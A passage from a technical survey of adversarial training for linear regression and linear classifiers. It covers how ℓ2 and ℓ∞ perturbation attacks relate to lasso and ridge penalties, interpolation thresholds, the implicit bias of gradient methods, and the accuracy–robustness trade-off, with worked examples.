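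The threshold can be much lower under an ℓ∞ attack. If 100 independent inputs with variance 1 each have a coefficient of 0.2, and the noise again has variance 1, the signal has the same variance as in the running example and the ℓ2 threshold is still 1.12. But the ℓ∞ norm of E[xy] is only 0.2, so an ℓ∞ attack makes the whole model useless at a radius of 0.112, about a ninth of one input's standard deviation.

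### Sparse solutions and shrunken ones

The ℓ1 norm has a kink wherever any coefficient is zero, while the ℓ2 norm has one only where all coefficients are zero. This is why training against ℓ∞ attacks removes inputs one at a time, and training against ℓ2 attacks shrinks all the coefficients until they reach zero together.

Suppose a regression has two independent normal inputs with variance 1, true coefficients of 2 and 0.5, and noise with variance 1. When the model is trained against an ℓ∞ attack, both coefficients fall by the same amount as the radius grows, until the smaller one reaches zero at a radius of 0.437, where the solution is (1.5, 0). Training against an ℓ2 attack of the same radius gives (1.556, 0.389), or 78 per cent of each true coefficient.

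For general inputs, let r̃ = r + ε‖θ‖₁ sign(r) be the residual after an ℓ∞ attack. Provided that no residual is exactly zero, the robust solution gives input j no weight if and only if its average product with r̃ is small enough:

|E[xⱼr̃]| ≤ ε E|r̃|.

If every coefficient is zero, r̃ is simply y, and the condition for all inputs together is the collapse condition above.

Ribeiro and colleagues compared the paths on real data, using ten measurements from each of 442 diabetes patients to predict disease progression. The path under ℓ∞ attacks was almost indistinguishable from the lasso's. The path under ℓ2 attacks closely resembled ridge regression's, except that the coefficients reached zero at a finite attack radius.

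Ribeiro and colleagues explain the similarity with a case in which the cross term has a constant weight. If the inputs have mean zero and every residual is positive, the mean absolute residual equals the mean output, whatever the coefficients are. An ℓ∞ attack then adds a lasso penalty plus a multiple of ‖θ‖₁². Residuals stay positive when all the outputs are positive and the coefficients are small, as on part of the diabetes path. This explanation works only for a model without an intercept, because fitting an intercept produces residuals of both signs. They also derive an approximate version that does not require positive residuals, for inputs with a symmetric distribution.

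### When robust regression is exactly a penalty

For a different adversary, the match with regularisation is exact on any dataset. Put the inputs in a matrix X, with one row for each of the n examples and one column for each input, and let the adversary add a matrix Δ. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, limit the length of each column of Δ, so that column j may change by at most cⱼ. They prove that

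max over Δ of ‖y − (X + Δ)θ‖₂ = ‖y − Xθ‖₂ + Σ cⱼ|θⱼ|.

The proof takes two steps:

1. The perturbed residual vector is r − Σ θⱼΔⱼ, where r is now the vector of all n residuals. By the triangle inequality, its length is at most ‖r‖₂ + Σ cⱼ|θⱼ|.
2. The adversary can reach this limit by choosing each column so that −θⱼΔⱼ points in the direction of r and has length cⱼ|θⱼ|. All the contributions then line up. (If r is zero, any common direction will do.)

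With equal limits, the right-hand side is the square-root lasso from the order-2 Wasserstein ball. It has the same solutions as the ordinary lasso, but with a different weight. Write each column limit as ε√n, so that ε is the root-mean-square change to an input across the examples. Differentiating both objectives shows that the lasso weight is then

λ = 2ε × (root-mean-square residual at the solution),

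as long as the residuals are not all zero. A lasso fit with λ = 0.2 and a root-mean-square residual of 1 is therefore also the best defence against an adversary that can change every input by 0.1 in root mean square.

This is useful for choosing a penalty when the size of the measurement errors is known. Other limits on Δ give other penalties. A limit on the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, adds a multiple of ‖θ‖₂, and Xu and colleagues show that a suitable limit exists for any norm penalty. The survey *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) describes similar results for support vector machines, a family of linear classifiers. The lasso equivalence now appears in the textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026). The book's summary mentions orthonormal inputs, but the proof above does not need that condition.

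Adversarial training limits the rows of Δ, so every example has the same limit ε. Limiting the columns instead bounds the average perturbation across examples, as the Wasserstein ball does. *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* (2014) shows that row limits are also equivalent to a plain norm penalty for two other losses, the mean absolute error and the largest absolute error. This follows from the worst-case identity, since adding ε‖θ‖* to every absolute residual adds the same amount to their mean and to their maximum. The equivalence fails for squared error because squaring the residuals produces the cross term.

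The equivalence also gives another explanation of sparsity. Xu and colleagues prove that an input can receive zero weight if some allowed perturbation of its column would make it irrelevant. For squared error, it is enough that an allowed perturbation could make the column orthogonal to the output and to all the inputs in use, because the column would then add no information.

Xu and colleagues also prove that an algorithm that favours sparse solutions cannot be stable, where stability means that removing one training example has little effect on the loss at any new point. The lasso is therefore unstable in this sense, even though it is robust to bounded changes in its inputs.

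The cross term has a practical advantage over the ordinary lasso penalty, because its weight adapts to the noise. The usual guarantees for the lasso require λ to grow in proportion to the noise level, which is rarely known. Ribeiro and colleagues prove a comparable guarantee for ℓ∞ adversarial training whenever

ε > 3 ‖Xᵀξ‖∞ / ‖ξ‖₁,

where ξ is the vector of noise values. Doubling the noise doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the required radius stays the same. For normal noise and bounded inputs, a radius proportional to √(log m / n) is enough, where m is the number of inputs. The true noise is unknown, so in an experiment on predicting a trait of wheat plants from genetic data they replaced ξ with random normal numbers. The resulting model performed about as well as a lasso whose weight they had tuned by cross-validation.

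### Models that fit every example

A linear model with more inputs than examples can usually fit the training data perfectly, which is called interpolation. The cross term then disappears, as it does with the noise-free targets of Xing and colleagues, and an attack raises the training loss from zero to exactly ε²‖θ‖*². The interpolating model with the smallest dual norm is therefore the most robust on the training data.

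One might still expect robust training to give up a little accuracy in exchange for smaller coefficients. At small radii it does not. Allowing small residuals costs 2ε‖θ‖*E|r|, which is proportional to ε, whereas the smaller norm saves an amount proportional to ε². Ribeiro and colleagues calculate the exact radius at which this balance changes. Let θ̂ be the interpolating solution with the smallest dual norm, and let α̂ be the vector that maximises α·y subject to ‖Xᵀα‖ ≤ 1. Its entries measure how quickly the smallest norm changes when the outputs change. Their Theorem 1 says that θ̂ minimises the robust loss if and only if ε is at most

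ε̄ = 1 / (n‖α̂‖∞).

A short argument, different from their proof, shows why θ̂ is optimal up to this radius:

1. By duality, α̂·y = ‖θ̂‖*. For any other θ with residuals r, the constraint on α̂ gives ‖θ‖* ≥ α̂·Xθ = ‖θ̂‖* − α̂·r.
2. The norm can therefore fall by at most ‖α̂‖∞ Σ|rᵢ|, which is n‖α̂‖∞ times the mean absolute residual.
3. If ε ≤ ε̄, then ε times this reduction is no more than the mean absolute residual. The average of |rᵢ| + ε‖θ‖* is then at least ε‖θ̂‖*.
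4. The average of the squares is at least the square of the average, so the robust loss of θ is at least ε²‖θ̂‖*², the robust loss of θ̂.

*Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* had already reported the same behaviour, but it gave only sufficient bounds on the radius, and the observed threshold often exceeded these bounds.

Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate the abrupt change with a single training example whose input x has Euclidean length 1 and whose output is 1. Under an ℓ2 attack, the best θ lies along the input, so θ = ax for some number a. The worst absolute error is |1 − a| + ε|a|, which is piecewise linear in a. Its minimum is at a = 1 when ε is below 1 and at a = 0 when ε is above 1, so the solution jumps from a perfect fit to zero as ε passes 1.

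With several examples, the path can have an intermediate stage between interpolation and collapse to zero. Suppose four examples have orthogonal inputs of length 1. Under ℓ2 attacks, the interpolation threshold is then ‖y‖₂/(4 max|yᵢ|) and the collapse threshold is ‖y‖₂/‖y‖₁. If all four outputs are 1, both thresholds are 0.5, so there is no intermediate stage. If one output is 5 and the others are 1, the solution interpolates up to a radius of 0.26 and is zero from 0.66. A single extreme output can therefore end interpolation at a much smaller radius.

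The parameter shift depends on which of its many solutions standard training reaches. Gradient descent on squared error, started from zero, finds the interpolating solution with the smallest ℓ2 norm, because every update is a linear combination of the training inputs. Robust training under ℓ2 attacks with a radius up to ε̄ gives exactly the same parameters, so the parameter shift, the increase in clean loss and the robust gain are all zero.

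Under ℓ∞ attacks, the two solutions usually differ, however small the radius. With a single example x = (2, 1) and y = 5, gradient descent finds (2, 1). For any positive radius below 2, ℓ∞ training finds (2.5, 0), which has an ℓ1 norm of 2.5 instead of 3. At a radius of 0.1, the smaller norm lowers the robust loss from 0.09 to 0.0625 without raising the clean loss. The proportional reduction is the same at any smaller radius.

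Ribeiro and colleagues tested the theorem in five settings: independent normal inputs, noisy measurements of a few hidden variables, random nonlinear features of the diabetes data, random projections of normal inputs, and the wheat data. In each, the training error dropped abruptly to zero at the predicted radius. By contrast, ridge regression and the lasso approached zero training error only as their penalty weights went to zero.

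In these experiments, ε̄ generally grew as the number of inputs increased, and always grew relative to the typical size of an input. Ribeiro and colleagues connect this growth to robustness on new data through the bound

√(test loss under attack) − √(clean test loss) ≤ (ε_test / ε̄) × √(training loss under an attack of radius ε̄).

The training loss in the bound is exactly ε̄²‖θ̂‖*², so ε̄ cancels and the right-hand side is ε_test‖θ̂‖*. A larger ε̄ therefore doesn't by itself tighten the bound. Adding inputs helps by reducing the norm of the solution. The norm must also match the attack. If training finds the smallest ℓ2 norm but the attacker has an ℓ∞ limit, the bound grows with the square root of the number of inputs, which is consistent with the vulnerability that earlier work found in such models.

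Interpolation also fits the noise in the outputs, and a small radius does not prevent this. On the wheat data with 1,000 genetic inputs, ℓ∞ training and the lasso, each with its best setting, made significantly better predictions for new plants than the interpolating solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm. The three methods became similar as the number of inputs increased. The best training radius did not always equal the attack radius at test time, so a user who knows the attacker's limit may still need to tune the training radius.

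Interpolation causes numerical trouble as well. One way to solve the robust problem uses the identity

(|r| + ε‖θ‖*)² = min over 0 < η < 1 of { r²/η + ε²‖θ‖*²/(1 − η) }.

With η fixed for every example, the ℓ2 problem is a ridge regression with weighted examples, which has a closed-form solution. The algorithm alternates between solving it and updating the weights. *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) uses this kind of scheme because it is faster than general-purpose convex solvers. Its implementation adds a small constant to the denominators because the updates can divide by zero as residuals vanish. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025) extends results from linear adversarial training to nonparametric regression, where the model is not a linear function of the original inputs.

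### How stochastic gradient descent approaches the solution

So far the robust minimiser has been the exact solution of a convex problem. Training on larger problems usually uses stochastic gradient descent, which updates the parameters after each example or small batch. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) analyses this process for linear regression with mean-zero normal inputs. Each step draws a new example, computes its worst ℓ2 perturbation exactly, and updates θ.

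Let c = √(2/π), and let q be the length of θ divided by the root-mean-square residual. Differentiating the robust loss gives

∇L(θ, ε) = (1 + cεq) ∇L(θ, 0) + 2(ε² + cε/q) θ.

This is the gradient of a ridge regression, multiplied by a factor that acts on the learning rate. If the nominal rate is γ, the effective learning rate and ridge weight are

γ_eff = γ(1 + cεq) and λ_eff = (ε² + cε/q) / (1 + cεq).

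The effective learning rate and ridge weight both change during training. When the coefficients are small and the residuals large, q is small, so the learning rate is close to γ and the ridge weight is high. As the model improves, q rises, which increases the learning rate and lowers the ridge weight. In the running example at ε = 0.5, the effective ridge weight falls from 8.7 when θ is 0.1 to 0.37 at the robust minimiser, while the effective learning rate rises from 1.02γ to 1.51γ. The final ridge weight matches the value in the table of the path to zero.

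The updates match those of ridge regression in average direction, but their randomness differs slightly. Sabelli proves that over a fixed training time, the two methods' clean losses and coefficient lengths differ by at most a constant times ε²(1/2 − 1/π). The constant does not depend on the number of inputs as long as the losses and coefficient lengths stay within fixed positive limits. The two methods also agree closely in his simulations.

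In standard least squares with noise-free outputs, every example has zero gradient at the true coefficients, so a constant learning rate below a fixed limit keeps reducing the expected distance to the solution. Sabelli proves that no constant rate can guarantee this in the adversarial version, because individual examples have nonzero gradients at the robust minimiser that cancel only on average. The largest safe learning rate therefore falls to zero as the parameters approach the minimiser, and any fixed rate eventually overshoots. This happens even at small radii where the standard and robust minimisers coincide. The adversary thus creates the same problem in noise-free data that ordinary label noise creates in standard least squares.

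If q settles to a constant value, the parameters approach a ridge solution in the high-dimensional limit:

θ∞ = (Σ + λ_eff I)⁻¹ Σθ₀,

where θ₀ holds the true coefficients and λ_eff is the effective ridge weight at that value of q. With a positive learning rate, the randomness of the updates affects q, so this need not be the ridge solution that minimises the robust loss. The two agree as the learning rate goes to zero.

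For noise-free data, Sabelli's formulas in this limit also give the radii at which the robust solution starts to differ from the true one and at which it becomes zero. Suppose two independent inputs have equal coefficients and variances of 1 and 0.01. The robust solution equals the true one up to a radius of 0.11, compared with 0.80 for equal variances, and is zero at radii of 1.25 and above. At a radius of 0.62, the effective ridge weight is 0.1, and the coefficient on the high-variance input is 91 per cent of its true value, while the other is 9 per cent.

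Sabelli proves that q stays between positive bounds, but his evidence that it converges comes only from simulations. He also studies two idealised schedules that adapt the learning rate at every step. Exact line search chooses the rate that most reduces the robust loss, while the Polyak step size chooses the rate that brings the parameters closest to the robust minimiser. When the inputs have very unequal variances and the radius is small, line search can take much shorter steps than the Polyak rule. A larger radius makes their step sizes more similar, because the effective ridge penalty evens out the curvature. Both schedules need information about the true solution that is unavailable in practice, so they serve as guides for designing practical schedules.

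## Linear classifiers that separate the data perfectly

Linear classification often has no finite solution, whereas linear regression has one even when it fits every training example exactly. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 and the classifier predicts the sign of the score θ·x. The logistic loss on an example is ln(1 + exp(−yθ·x)), which falls towards zero as yθ·x grows but never reaches it. The training data are linearly separable if some θ gives every example a score with the correct sign. Doubling that θ lowers the loss on every example, so no finite θ minimises the average loss. As *From Approximation to Emergence* explains, the weights grow without limit during training, while their direction slowly converges.

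The small-shift formulas fail here because they start from a standard minimiser θ(0) that does not exist. Stopping training early does not fix this. As training continues and the weights grow, the Hessian approaches zero, its inverse becomes larger, and a first-order formula is accurate over a smaller range of radii. The length of θ does not affect the predicted classes, however, so we can still compare the directions that standard and robust training produce.

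### Margins under attack

The product yθ·x is the score margin of an example, and it is positive when the classifier is right. Moving x by δ changes the score margin by yθ·δ, and the worst allowed δ lowers it by ε‖θ‖*, whatever the example. The robust logistic loss is therefore

ln(1 + exp(−yθ·x + ε‖θ‖*)).

This is logistic regression with a norm penalty, but the penalty is inside the loss. If we added λ‖θ‖* to the average loss instead, long weight vectors would eventually cost more than they save, and a finite minimiser would exist for any positive λ. Inside the loss, the penalty is subtracted from the score margin, and both grow in proportion to the length of θ. What matters is their ratio. The margin of a classifier is

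min over i of yᵢθ·xᵢ / ‖θ‖*,

which, for a classifier that gets every example right, is the distance from the decision boundary to the closest training example, measured in the attack's norm. If the margin exceeds ε, every score margin stays positive under attack, and lengthening θ brings the robust loss as close to zero as we like.

Let γ be the largest margin that any direction achieves. When ε is below γ, both the clean loss and the robust loss approach zero as the same weights grow. In this limit, robust training does not increase the clean loss on the training data.

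### Which direction training finds

Many directions usually separate the data, and the loss does not single one out. The training algorithm's tendency to end up at a particular solution is its implicit bias. Gradient descent on the standard logistic loss tends to the direction with the largest ℓ2 margin. Late in training, each example's pull on the weights is proportional to exp(−yθ·x), so the examples closest to the boundary dominate the updates, which turn θ so as to move the boundary away from them. (Its counterpart in regression is the minimum-norm interpolating solution.)

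Li, Fang and colleagues (2019) showed in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* that, under ℓ2 attacks with ε below γ, gradient descent on the robust loss converges to the same direction as standard training. The attack subtracts ε from the ℓ2 margin of every direction, so the direction with the largest margin stays the same.

Under ℓ∞ attacks, the amount subtracted depends on the direction. Gradient descent then tends to the θ that maximises

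min over i of (yᵢθ·xᵢ − ε‖θ‖₁) / ‖θ‖₂.

The attack replaces each training point with a box that extends ε in every coordinate, and gradient descent finds the θ that separates these boxes with the largest ℓ2 margin. Li and colleagues show that this θ, up to scaling, also minimises a mixture of the ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms, subject to every score margin being at least 1. The ℓ1 norm gets more weight as ε grows, and the solution approaches the direction with the largest ℓ∞ margin as ε approaches γ.

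### A weight vector that turns

Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, use a dataset small enough to solve by hand. It has two points, (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), both with label +1. (Reflecting one point through the origin and changing its label to −1 would give the same problem, because only the product yx matters.)

The point (1/2, 1/4) is closer to the origin, and the standard solution points towards it, in the direction (2, 1). An ℓ∞ attack of radius ε puts a box around each point. For ε up to 1/4, the corner (1/2 − ε, 1/4 − ε) is the part of the boxes nearest the origin, and the robust solution points towards it. From ε = 1/4, the robust solution gives the second feature zero weight.

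| Training radius ε (ℓ∞) | Direction of θ | Angle from the first axis | ℓ2 margin | ℓ∞ margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.894, 0.447) | 26.6° | 0.559 | 0.417 |
| 0.1 | (0.936, 0.351) | 20.6° | 0.556 | 0.432 |
| 0.2 | (0.986, 0.164) | 9.5° | 0.534 | 0.464 |
| 0.25 up to 0.5 | (1, 0) | 0° | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Robust training produces a smaller ℓ2 margin and a larger ℓ∞ margin than standard training. The effect on the losses depends on the attack radius. At a radius of 0.3, the standard direction still classifies every point correctly under any ℓ∞ attack, so both models' robust losses go to zero as their weights grow. At a radius of 0.45, an attack can reverse the standard model's prediction on (1/2, 1/4). Its robust loss then grows without limit as its weights grow, while the robustly trained model's robust loss still goes to zero. The robust gain is therefore unbounded, although both models'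 clean losses go to zero.

Training approaches these limits very slowly. At ε = 1/4, the weight on the first feature grows like ln t, where t is the number of steps, and the weight on the second grows like ln ln t. Feng and Paudice prove that the distance from the limiting direction is close to ln ln t / ln t for large t. After a million steps this ratio is about 0.19, so the weight vector is still about 11 degrees from its limiting direction.

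### Faster progress on clean data

Training against ℓ2 attacks does not change the limiting direction of θ, but gradient descent approaches it faster. The length of θ grows roughly like ln t / γ in standard training and like ln t / (γ − ε) under ℓ2 attacks, so θ is eventually 20 times as long when ε is 0.95γ. Li and colleagues show that the part of θ perpendicular to the limiting direction stays bounded, so θ becomes better aligned with that direction as it grows.

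The clean loss also falls faster in robust training. Li and colleagues analyse the exponential loss exp(−yθ·x) because it behaves like the logistic loss at large score margins. For this loss, an ℓ2 attack multiplies the average loss by exactly exp(ε‖θ‖₂). The robust loss falls roughly like 1/t, so the clean loss falls roughly like t to the power −γ/(γ − ε). With ε = 0.95γ the power is −20, compared with −1 in standard training. After the same number of steps, robust training can have the lower clean loss even on the training data, because standard training has not reached a minimum.

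In their strongest result, Li and colleagues let ε approach γ as the planned number of steps T increases. The error in direction then falls as 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors, instead of 1/log T. Using this schedule requires knowing γ, which a large-margin method is supposed to find. They confirmed the speed-up on four points in the plane with ε = 0.95γ. They also trained networks with one hidden layer to distinguish the digits 2 and 9 in MNIST. Adversarial training again reduced the clean training loss faster, though its advantage shrank as the networks became wider.

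Li and colleagues' analysis requires small steps, and under ℓ∞ attacks the permitted step size shrinks exponentially with the square root of the number of inputs. Feng and Paudice prove that the limiting direction is the same for any constant step size, but the loss can still fluctuate. In standard logistic regression, large steps make the loss fluctuate at first, but it then falls steadily and can fall faster than with small steps. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the robust loss can keep rising occasionally however long training continues. For any radius and any number of steps, Feng and Paudice construct a separable dataset on which the robust loss after that many steps is still above a positive constant that depends only on the radius.

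### When the radius exceeds the margin

Once ε is greater than γ, every direction has at least one example that the attack can push across the boundary. Longer weights make the loss on that example grow, so the robust loss has a finite minimiser again. Li and colleagues show that this minimiser also solves a standard problem with an added penalty λ‖θ‖*. The matching weight is

λ = ε × (clean loss at the robust minimiser),

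for the exponential loss. Their proof uses the robust loss in place of the clean loss, which makes λ too large by a factor of exp(ε‖θ‖*). They also describe the minimiser as unique. That is true under ℓ2 attacks, but if a dataset contains the same input twice, an ℓ∞ attack leaves the split between the two coefficients undetermined.

If the radius is larger still, the minimiser is zero, as in linear regression. The same argument gives the condition for this, ‖E[yx]‖ ≤ ε, where the norm is the one that bounds the attack.

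For the two points above, E[yx] is (0.5, 0.375). Under ℓ2 attacks, γ is 0.559 and the solution reaches zero at a radius of 0.625, so it is finite and nonzero only in the narrow range between them. At a radius of 0.6, the exponential loss gives θ = (4.36, 2.89), with a clean loss of 0.041 and a robust loss of 0.94, only slightly below the loss of 1 at θ = 0. The direction has turned away from the one with the largest ℓ2 margin, to 33.6 degrees, because every example, rather than only the closest, now influences the solution. Under ℓ∞ attacks both thresholds are 0.5, so the weights jump from infinitely long to zero as the radius passes 0.5.

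### When the algorithm favours the wrong norm

Gradient descent favours a small ℓ2 norm, whichever attack it trains against. The mixed norm in the ℓ∞ result is a compromise between this bias and the attack. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) studied how much this compromise worsens predictions on new data.

Steepest descent generalises gradient descent by taking the step that most reduces the loss among all steps of a given size, measured in a chosen norm. On separable data, steepest descent with infinitesimally small steps tends to the robust classifier whose weights are smallest in that norm. When the norm is dual to the attack's norm, robust training does not change the limiting direction. For example, coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient, is steepest descent in the ℓ1 norm, and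 ℓ1 is dual to the ℓ∞ norm. Under an ℓ∞ attack on the two points above, it tends to (1, 0) at every radius below 0.5, including zero, which is standard training.

Changing the architecture can have the same effect as changing the algorithm. A diagonal linear network writes each weight as θⱼ = aⱼ² − bⱼ² and trains a and b. It can represent the same classifiers as a standard linear model, but the smallest aⱼ² + bⱼ² that gives a weight θⱼ is |θⱼ|. Gradient descent tends towards a small ℓ2 norm in a and b, so it also tends towards a small ℓ1 norm in θ. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that the parameters converge to a stationary point of the corresponding ℓ1 minimisation problem if the robust loss goes to zero, and they expect this point to be the global solution.

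Their bounds on the error for new data show when the choice of norm should matter. Let w be the true weight vector and d the number of inputs. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the robust part of the bound is proportional to ε‖w‖₁ for solutions with a small ℓ1 norm and to ε√d‖w‖₂ for solutions with a small ℓ2 norm. With 512 inputs, of which four have a true weight of 1 and the rest zero, these quantities are 4ε and about 45ε. If all 512 weights are 1, both are 512ε. The part of the bound that does not depend on ε can be smaller for either kind of solution. When the true weights are dense and the inputs are mostly zeros, it is so much smaller for the ℓ2 solution that the ℓ1 solution may be worse even under ℓ∞ attacks.

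Tsilivis and colleagues tested this with 512 inputs and training sets of 64 to 1,024 examples. They estimated the largest ℓ∞ margin γ of each training set and set the attack radius to a fraction of it. With four nonzero true weights and dense inputs, coordinate descent and the diagonal network already beat gradient descent in standard training, and an attack radius of γ/4 widened the difference. With dense weights and dense inputs, the three methods generalised about equally well in standard training. At a radius of γ/2, gradient descent was more than 20 percentage points behind on the smallest training sets, a much larger difference than the bounds suggest. However, gradient descent was more accurate on clean test data at this radius.

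The choice of algorithm matters most at intermediate radii. At ε = γ, only the classifiers with the largest ℓ∞ margin still separate the attacked data. If only one direction has that margin, every algorithm that separates the attacked data must find it.

Tsilivis and colleagues also tested neural networks. They compared gradient descent with sign descent, which changes every weight by the same amount and uses the gradient only to set the direction of the change. They chose sign descent because they found coordinate descent hard to run on networks. On 250 images of the digits 2 and 7, networks with one hidden layer reached similar accuracy with either algorithm in standard training. In adversarial training with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.2, both algorithms produced networks that classified every attacked training image correctly, but those trained with sign descent were 4.11 percentage points more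 accurate on attacked test images, averaged over three runs.

With convolutional networks and all ten digits, gradient descent did better instead, usually by more with fewer training images and larger radii. The linear theory does not predict which algorithm will do better. In a linear model, sign descent, which is steepest descent in the ℓ∞ norm, is a poor match for ℓ∞ attacks, yet it did better in the simpler network. The experiments support the narrower claim that two algorithms with equally good robust training accuracy can differ more on attacked test data than they do in standard training.

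The same issue arises with Adam, which rescales the step for each parameter. According to *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026), earlier work found that standard training with Adam approaches the largest ℓ2 margin if the small constant in its denominator is fixed and positive. Without the constant, Adam instead tends towards weights whose largest entry is small.

### Choosing the penalty explicitly

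A user can also add a penalty to the robust loss and choose its norm directly. In *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) replace the bounds with exact predictions for this case. They let the number of examples n and the number of inputs d grow at a fixed ratio n/d. The inputs are independent standard normal variables, the labels come from a linear rule that may include noise, and the attack radius scales with d so that the attack neither vanishes nor overwhelms the signal. The penalty is λ times the sum of |θⱼ|ʳ, and they tune λ separately for each order r.

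In this limit, the error rates depend only on the overlap between θ and the true weights, the ℓ2 length of θ, and its dual norm. The robust error rate is the clean error rate plus the boundary error, the share of examples that the classifier labels correctly but an attack can make it mislabel.

Under ℓ∞ attacks, the ℓ1 penalty outperforms the ℓ2 penalty when data are scarce and the radius is large. Its advantage comes from the boundary error, which goes to zero as n/d goes to zero for the ℓ1 penalty but not for the ℓ2 or ℓ3 penalties. At that extreme, the ℓ1 classifier is hard to attack but does little better than guessing, since there are too few examples to learn the true weights. Simulations with 1,000 inputs agreed with the predictions.

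The best penalty can lie between ℓ1 and ℓ2. With as many examples as inputs, the best order r moved smoothly from 2 towards 1 as the radius grew, so an intermediate r had the lowest robust error at moderate radii. Vilucchio and colleagues found a similar pattern for attacks that can move some combinations of inputs further than others. The penalty based on the dual norm gave the lowest robust error, and its advantage grew with the radius. These comparisons assume a well-tuned λ and normally distributed inputs, and a user with real data would have to choose r by validation.

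### Alternating between attack and refitting

The convergence results above are for algorithms that take one gradient step and then compute a new attack. If the model is instead refitted completely to each set of attacked data, training can fail to converge, even for a linear classifier, as Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues prove in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*.

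Training can be modelled as a game in which the adversary and the model alternate, each giving the best response to the other's last move. In this game, each feature has mean μⱼ for label +1 and −μⱼ for label −1, and the features are independent given the label. The model minimises the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yθ·x), plus an ℓ2 penalty. Under an ℓ∞ attack, which can change each feature by up to ε, a feature is non-robust if |μⱼ| is at most ε, because the adversary can then move its mean to zero or past it.

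Suppose a feature has mean μ = 0.2 and the perturbation radius is 0.5. If the model gives the feature a positive weight, the adversary shifts its mean to −0.3, and the refitted model gives it a negative or zero weight. If the weight is negative, the adversary shifts the mean to 0.7, and the next refit makes the weight positive or zero again. Balcan and colleagues prove that with enough non-robust features and a strong enough penalty, the weights never converge.

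The two-point example has a similar cycle. At ε = 1/4, an attack on the standard direction (2, 1) moves the points to (1/4, 0) and (1/4, 1/4), and the largest-margin refit is (1, 0). The second feature now has no weight, so moving it does not change the loss. If the adversary leaves it unchanged, the attacked points are (1/4, 1/4) and (1/4, 1/2), and the refit is (1, 1). The next attack leads back to (1, 0), and the cycle repeats. At (1, 1) the ℓ∞ margin is 0.375, worse than the 0.417 from standard training.

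The procedure fails because each refit holds the worst perturbation fixed while the parameters change a lot. Danskin's theorem justifies holding it fixed when computing a gradient, but not when solving the whole outer problem.

The game has an equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own move. At equilibrium, the adversary shifts each non-robust feature by exactly its mean, which makes the feature useless, and the model gives it zero weight. Balcan and colleagues prove that every equilibrium has the same classifier. Alternating refits do not reach this equilibrium because, once a weight is zero, many attacks are equally good for the adversary, and only some keep the weight at zero.

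The solution is to substitute the closed-form attack into the loss before training. For the hinge loss, the model then minimises the average of

max(0, 1 − yθ·x + ε‖θ‖₁)

plus the ℓ2 penalty. This is an ordinary minimisation problem, and Balcan and colleagues prove that its solution also gives non-robust features zero weight. In a synthetic experiment with 10,000 training examples, the weights kept fluctuating under alternating training, and the resulting model classified all clean test data correctly but had zero accuracy under attack. With the attack substituted into the loss, the weights were much more stable.

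Another option is to keep the attacked points from earlier rounds. In the two-point example, this stops the cycle immediately, because every refit gives (1, 0) once (1/4, 0) is in the training set. It does not work as well in general. In *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019) consider refits that may return any classifier separating all the original and attacked points so far. Even with two training points, the number of rounds needed to guarantee a given margin can then grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

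Gradient steps avoid this problem. Charles and colleagues show that under ℓ2 attacks, gradient descent on the attacked data reaches a margin of ε in a number of steps polynomial in 1/(γ − ε), while standard gradient descent may need exponentially many. Adversarial training of deep networks usually computes a new attack before every update, so it is closer to these gradient methods than to the game with full refits. However, it cannot use the substitution because a deep network has no closed-form attack.

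## When robustness lowers accuracy and when it does not

For a classifier, the clean loss on the training data usually matters less than the share of new examples it gets right. Robust training sometimes lowers this share a lot, sometimes leaves it unchanged and sometimes raises it. Researchers often speak of a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, a phrase that covers three separate claims:

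- For some data distributions, the classifier with the lowest robust error makes more errors on clean data than the best standard classifier, even with unlimited data and computing power.
- With a limited training set, robust training produces a model that makes more errors on new clean data than standard training does.
- The robust training methods in current use produce less accurate networks, although better methods might not.

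If a network loses accuracy under adversarial training, the cause may be the data distribution, too few examples or a poor method. Evidence for one of these causes need not support the others.

### One reliable feature and many weak ones

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a distribution for which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of d further features is normal with variance 1 and mean ηy, where η is small.

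When p = 0.95, d = 900 and η = 0.1, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 54 per cent of the time. But the average of all 900 has mean 0.1y and standard deviation 1/30, so its sign is right 99.87 per cent of the time. Under an ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.2, the adversary can subtract 0.2y from every weak feature. The average then has mean −0.1y, and its sign is almost always wrong. The attack cannot change the sign of the first feature.

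| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| First feature only | 95% | 95% |
| Average of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| Best clean classifier, using all features | 99.95% | at most 1% |

The last figure comes from Tsipras and colleagues' Theorem 2.1, which covers every classifier and any ℓ∞ radius of at least 2η:

accuracy under attack ≤ [p/(1 − p)] × clean error rate.

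With p = 0.95, the factor is 19. A classifier with 99 per cent clean accuracy therefore has at most 19 per cent accuracy under attack, and one with 96 per cent has at most 76 per cent. At 95 per cent the bound is also 95 per cent, which the first feature alone achieves. The proof takes four steps:

1. Let A be the classifier's error rate on clean examples whose first feature agrees with the label, and B its error rate on those whose first feature disagrees. The clean error rate is pA + (1 − p)B.
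2. The attack gives the weak features the distribution that belongs to the label −y. If the first feature agrees with y, the attacked example looks just like a clean example of class −y whose first feature disagrees with its label. The classifier wrongly predicts y for those clean examples at rate B, so it is right about the attacked ones at rate B.
3. Likewise, it is right at rate A about attacked examples whose first feature disagrees with the label. Its accuracy under this attack is pB + (1 − p)A.
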